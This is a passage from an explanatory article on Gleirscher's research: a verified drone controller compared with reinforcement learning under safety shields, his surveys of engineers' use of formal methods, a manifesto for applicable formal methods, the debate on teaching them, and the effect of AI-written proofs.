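The core of the proof follows the algorithm backwards from the last step, where the winning states are exactly the safe goal states. Each step back adds exactly those states from which some acceleration leads into the existing set, whatever the wind does. The theorem turns four successful examples into a general claim, and an engineer can check its conditions before take-off. However, it applies only to the simplified drone on its grid, and the guarantee no longer holds if a gust exceeds the assumed limit. Gleirscher suggests the argument could help meet European certification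 requirements for small passenger-carrying aircraft that take off vertically, but he does not work through a certification case.

### Exhaustive search or learning

Many engineers would train such a controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy through trial and error, guided by rewards. This method is usually much faster in use than an exhaustive search. Gleirscher and Hönnecke object that its guarantees are partial, imprecise or missing, because training may never cover some situations. The controller's behaviour can be explained only after the fact, and finding the cause of a failure may require more training. The controller may also cope badly with obstacles unlike those it trained on. Training is limited or costly, and on a real machine it needs active supervision.

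The best reply is to have a separate component, rather than the learned policy, provide the guarantee. This component, often called a shield, checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022) applies this to a vehicle that learns on a physical track. Its safety controller calculates the next state and allows an action only if that state is safe and leaves another safe action available. This allows training on the real vehicle without crashes, but it is also the kind of active supervision that Gleirscher and Hönnecke consider a drawback. The experimenters removed the safety controller for the final test, so the guarantee did not cover that test.

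*Safe-ROS* (2025) uses a formally verified safety system to monitor an unverified autonomous controller during operation, on a mobile robot for nuclear inspection. The safety system can intervene, but the verified property covers only basic safety behaviour. The paper acknowledges that it does not formally establish how the safety of the whole system follows from the interaction of the two parts. This arrangement resembles Gleirscher's own cobot cell, where a verified safety controller oversees machines that do other work.

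Gleirscher concedes in the companion paper that deep reinforcement learning could replace his search and preserve safety and progress towards the goal, as long as a shield remains in place and the route keeps its obstacle-free margin. He does not prove this for any particular learning method, and he leaves the best combination to future work. His first objection therefore applies mainly to learning without a shield. The objection about explanations is harder to answer, because a shield can be used to explain why an action was blocked, but not why the learned controller chose one safe action over another. It remains unclear whether exhaustive search is worth its computing time, because he and Hönnecke did not run a learned controller on their four settings.

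### After Bremen

Gleirscher's companion paper of February 2025 cites the drone study as a Bremen working paper, so he was probably still connected with the university then. His bibliographic entry now lists Bremen as a former affiliation. A recruitment notice from ENSTA Paris, an engineering school, advertises a postdoctoral position in a team working on robust robotics and the control of small groups of drones, ideally starting in early 2026. The subject is close to his, but the notice is signed only "MG", which does not establish that he works there.

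## His surveys of engineers and his case for formal methods

All of Gleirscher's technical work depends on formal methods, but engineers of safety-critical systems use them much less than researchers had expected. Some of the practitioners he interviewed for his thesis were content with spreadsheets. From 2017, he and his co-authors studied the reasons for this low use on a larger scale, and later argued for changes in research, regulation and teaching.

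### Who uses formal methods, and what stops them

In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler, who was then at TUM, surveyed engineers and researchers who work on critical software. They collected 216 responses between August 2017 and March 2019, and the 2020 journal version reports the full results. They advertised an online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, specialist mailing lists and newsletters, and personally invited more than 30 people, whom they asked to pass it on. They estimated that they could have reached up to 20,000 people, of whom 1 to 2% replied.

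The questionnaire had 13 questions. Respondents described where, why and in what role they had used formal methods, and how they intended to use them in future. They then rated seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough challenge.

Of the 216 respondents, 180 had already applied formal methods in at least one field, and half had done so as engineers or consultants. They used these methods mainly to specify and inspect systems and to provide assurance. Few used them for synthesis, which is central to Gleirscher's own cobot work. Private interest motivated them more than regulators did.

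Most respondents wanted to use formal methods more. Of the 36 who had never applied them, 26 intended to start, while only nine past users intended to stop. Planned use rose in every industrial role but stayed level among researchers and lecturers. People with more experience of a particular kind of method were more likely to want to use it again.

Respondents ranked scalability, a method's ability to cope with large and varied systems, as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Practitioners worried more about scalability, while people without practical experience worried more about skills. Respondents who planned to reduce their use of formal methods ranked poor tools as the top obstacle. Several respondents added lack of resources, poor fit with existing processes, and doubts about practical value, which the questionnaire had left out. Gleirscher and Marmsoler concluded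 that formal methods are "probably more underused than oversold", and that users find them useful but hard to use.

The evidence that formal methods are useful is less direct than the evidence that they are hard to use. The survey had no questions about benefits. These were inferred from respondents' wish to use the methods more, based on a psychological model in which perceived usefulness predicts intention. But an engineer may also want to use a method out of curiosity, and private interest was the strongest motive in this sample.

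The sample is the larger problem. Many of the channels were forums for people who already cared about formal methods or safety standards, and respondents were self-selected. The authors acknowledge a bias towards experts. They note that 216 responses exceed the 196 needed for a margin of error below 7% in a population of about 100,000, but that calculation holds only for a random sample. They also compared the first 114 responses with the later 102 and found no significant difference on the questions they checked. Since both groups came through the same channels, the comparison is weak evidence that the sample represents engineers in general. The survey is a good guide to what troubles people who know formal methods, but it can't reliably show how many engineers would adopt them.

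The complaints date back at least to 1993, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a survey of 111 responses that reached nearly identical conclusions, although it did not mention scalability.

A second survey, Gleirscher and Nyokabi's *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), covered safety practitioners whether or not they used formal methods. It received 124 responses, 93 of them complete, between July and September 2017. Respondents valued expert opinion, experience from earlier projects and case reports most when making safety decisions. For every field in the questionnaire, at least half of those who answered thought the available standards and methods were only slightly adequate or not adequate. Only 58 respondents gave a usable rating of formal methods, and their median answer was a "medium" positive impact. Gleirscher and Nyokabi stress that this rating, too,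 is an opinion and does not measure whether the methods work.

### Robots as the test case

In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock examined formal methods themselves rather than users' opinions of them. A robot needs several kinds of model. One describes how the internal state of its software changes, another how it reacts to outside events, and a third how its body moves. Each formal method handles only some of these aspects, so Gleirscher and his co-authors call for integrated formal methods, using several methods together and giving their models a common mathematical meaning so that engineers can combine the results.

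They list five strengths and five weaknesses, which pair up by subject:

| Subject | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | More precise models and requirements, and earlier detection of design errors | Hard to learn and apply, and poorly taught |
| Experience so far | Many case studies from industrial and academic laboratories | Too few comparative studies, especially of robots |
| Evidence | Study designs and benchmarks are available | No convincing proof of effectiveness |
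| Models | Abstraction draws attention to the properties that matter | Gaps between model and implementation can undo the benefit |
| Integration | Joint reasoning about software, electronics and mechanics | No agreed framework for doing it |

One of their working hypotheses is that there is "no stable path to assured autonomy" without integrated methods. This is bold given the right-hand column, but they present it as something for research to test.

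Regulation had done little to encourage adoption. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178C "highly recommend" formal methods at most, even for the most critical systems. Gleirscher and colleagues also consider the parts of these standards on specifications and hazard analysis below the state of the art. In a more encouraging example from medical devices, researchers translated American regulatory requirements for an infusion pump's user interface into formal ones and verified the interface with a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs.

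Accident reports could show whether formal methods would have prevented real harm, but they are rarely detailed enough. Gleirscher and his colleagues had earlier examined 377 reports and found that few documented root causes well enough to reveal what had gone wrong in development. The article's example is a fatal crash involving unintended acceleration in a Toyota. Investigators first blamed floor mats and sticking pedals. A second investigation, by NASA experts, was inconclusive. A third, based on code reviews, found defects in the control software that were likely causes.

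The authors want deeper accident investigations, stricter guidance on specifications, and funding that lasts longer than a doctoral project to move research into industry. They also cite a proposal to compare ten projects that use formal methods with ten similar projects that do not, which would do more to show whether formal methods help than another survey would.

### Ten principles for a usable method

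Gleirscher, van de Pol and Woodcock (2023), in *A manifesto for applicable formal methods*, put more of the responsibility on the people who develop the methods. Jaco van de Pol is a professor of computer science at Aarhus University. The three suspect that engineers hold back because the methods are not yet applicable enough. In their terms, a method is applicable if the expected benefit justifies the cost, or if the cost of doing without it would be unacceptable. They set out ten principles:

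1. Scope: developers should define which systems and tasks the method suits.
2. Methodology: users need step-by-step guidance, including ways to simplify a model or split it into parts.
3. Integration: the method should fit the design techniques, programming languages and work processes that engineers already use.
4. Explainability: after a proof, it should be clear exactly what the proof establishes and under which assumptions. Ideally, others can check the result independently.
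5. Automation: tools should take over the tedious steps.
6. Scalability: the effort should stay manageable for systems of realistic size.
7. Transfer: the method should come with teaching material from which average graduate students and experienced engineers can learn it.
8. Usefulness: studies should show what would have been different with a conventional method.
9. Ease of use: people with suitable skills should get results with reasonable effort.
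10. Evaluation: developers should support all these claims with credible evidence, and report limitations as well as benefits.

No method has to satisfy all ten at once. Usefulness is probably the hardest to demonstrate, because that requires a fair comparison with ordinary engineering. The York cobot study mainly compared a cell with a safety controller to one without, which is not such a comparison.

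The manifesto cites impressive uses of formal methods by Intel to check chip designs, by railway companies for signalling, and by Amazon and Facebook on their infrastructure. But Gleirscher and his colleagues concede that nobody has rigorously measured the benefits across a representative range of projects, and that the success stories "cannot underpin a strong argument" for wider use in industry. Companies want evidence of the benefits before they invest in formal methods, and much of it can come only from companies that have already done so.

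### Should every computer scientist learn them?

In one edition of its guidelines for university curricula, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) called formal methods important but declined to say that every computer science graduate would need them at work. The guidelines led the teaching committee of Formal Methods Europe (FME) to organise a special issue of the journal *Formal Aspects of Computing*, according to FME's *Does every Computer Scientist need to know Formal Methods?* (2024). Gleirscher was one of ten authors of an article with the same title in that journal, dated December 2024. Manfred Broy, his former thesis supervisor, was the first author.

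In *Does Every Computer Scientist Need to Know Formal Methods?*, Broy, Brucker and colleagues argue that every computer scientist does. They draw a comparison with databases: not every graduate will work with them, but all should understand how computers store and manage data. They also argue that programs are formal objects, so computer scientists should know how to reason about them formally. They would teach everyone the foundations and a selection of important methods, and teach specialised methods only to students in the relevant fields.

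They also expect a practical benefit in programming classes, where students often start coding before they have understood the task. Writing a model first forces them to slow down. In a course at Carnegie Mellon University, students first build robot controllers they only believe are correct, and later build ones they formally verify. The first designs contain bugs despite good programming practice, and formal methods reveal them.

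This supports teaching formal methods, but not the article's harsher claim that developers unaware of their benefits "cannot be called computer scientists or software engineers". The article gives no figures on whether graduates with this training write safer software.

For industry, they propose making formal methods cheaper through automation, making them more accessible through familiar tools, and improving education. For example, engineers could keep using the diagrams they know while software gives those diagrams a precise meaning and checks them.

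### Cost, skill and models that miss reality

Valmari and Halttunen, two computer scientists at the University of Jyväskylä, conclude in a paper on the same teaching debate that formal methods are still too expensive for anything but specialised use. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock quote an older estimate of the work involved. If Windows 7 contained 32,000 algorithms that needed proofs, and a qualified engineer completed four a day, the work would take 8,000 working days, or about 36 years.

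Gleirscher and colleagues reply that proof is no longer mostly manual work, because tools now automate much of it. They add that the first project takes most of the effort, and that from the second or third similar system onwards, the benefit can be up to ten times the cumulative effort. Broy and colleagues accept that not all software needs formal development. The disagreement is therefore partly about which software does, and both sides include critical systems such as cobots and railway signals.

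Some also doubt whether proof is necessary at all. The computer scientist Tony Hoare once asked how software had become so reliable without it. The usual answer is better programming languages, inspection and testing, and the manifesto acknowledges that modern languages already include much of what researchers once called formal methods. But it argues that software has since become far more complex and spread into more critical uses. This is plausible, but it makes the missing comparisons with conventional engineering even more important.

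According to the same older source, about 5% of staff have the necessary training. Gleirscher and his co-authors largely accept this objection about skills. They propose continued education and building proof assistants into the tools that engineers use every day.

The hardest objection is that a proof concerns a model, which may not match the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that control programs developed in simulation may fail on real hardware because real motion is so difficult to simulate. Gleirscher and colleagues answer that no model is exact, so engineers should judge a model by how much it tells them about a particular problem. They also point to efforts to verify compilers and hardware as well as individual programs, which narrows the gap between a program and the machine that runs it. Neither reply closes the gap between the machine and its surroundings. Broy and colleagues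 add that formal work exposes hidden assumptions so that engineers can question them, though this helps only if someone does.

### AI-written proofs and programs

Recent progress in AI considerably weakens the cost objection. AI systems now write long proofs that a proof checker can confirm automatically, so engineers don't have to trust the AI, and an estimate based on four handmade proofs a day is out of date. Fewer people who can write proofs are needed. But while a mathematical conjecture comes with an exact statement to prove, someone has to write that statement for a cobot or a set of brakes and decide whether it fits the real machine, so specifying replaces proving as the scarce skill. The saving in industry is also uncertain, because modelling the machine and keeping the model up to date cost money too.

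In the 2023 manifesto, Gleirscher and his co-authors warn that if programmers increasingly describe what they want and leave the coding to AI, those without training in specification will struggle to get adequate software. They add that engineers may have to reverse-engineer automatically generated programs, at considerable expense, before they can verify them. Broy and colleagues expect AI to increase the need for precise specifications, and propose formal checks of the code it produces.

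They are more cautious about verifying AI systems themselves. A trained network's behaviour depends on its data, it contains no human-written algorithm to analyse, and its specification is often just an acceptable error rate. A car that recognises 99.99% of stop signs may meet its target and still cause a fatal accident by missing one. Gleirscher objects to reinforcement learning in drones for similar reasons.

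On regulation, Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock call for better safety standards for robots and other autonomous machines. In these joint publications, Gleirscher and his co-authors take no position on laws written specifically for AI or on whether highly capable AI could escape human control.
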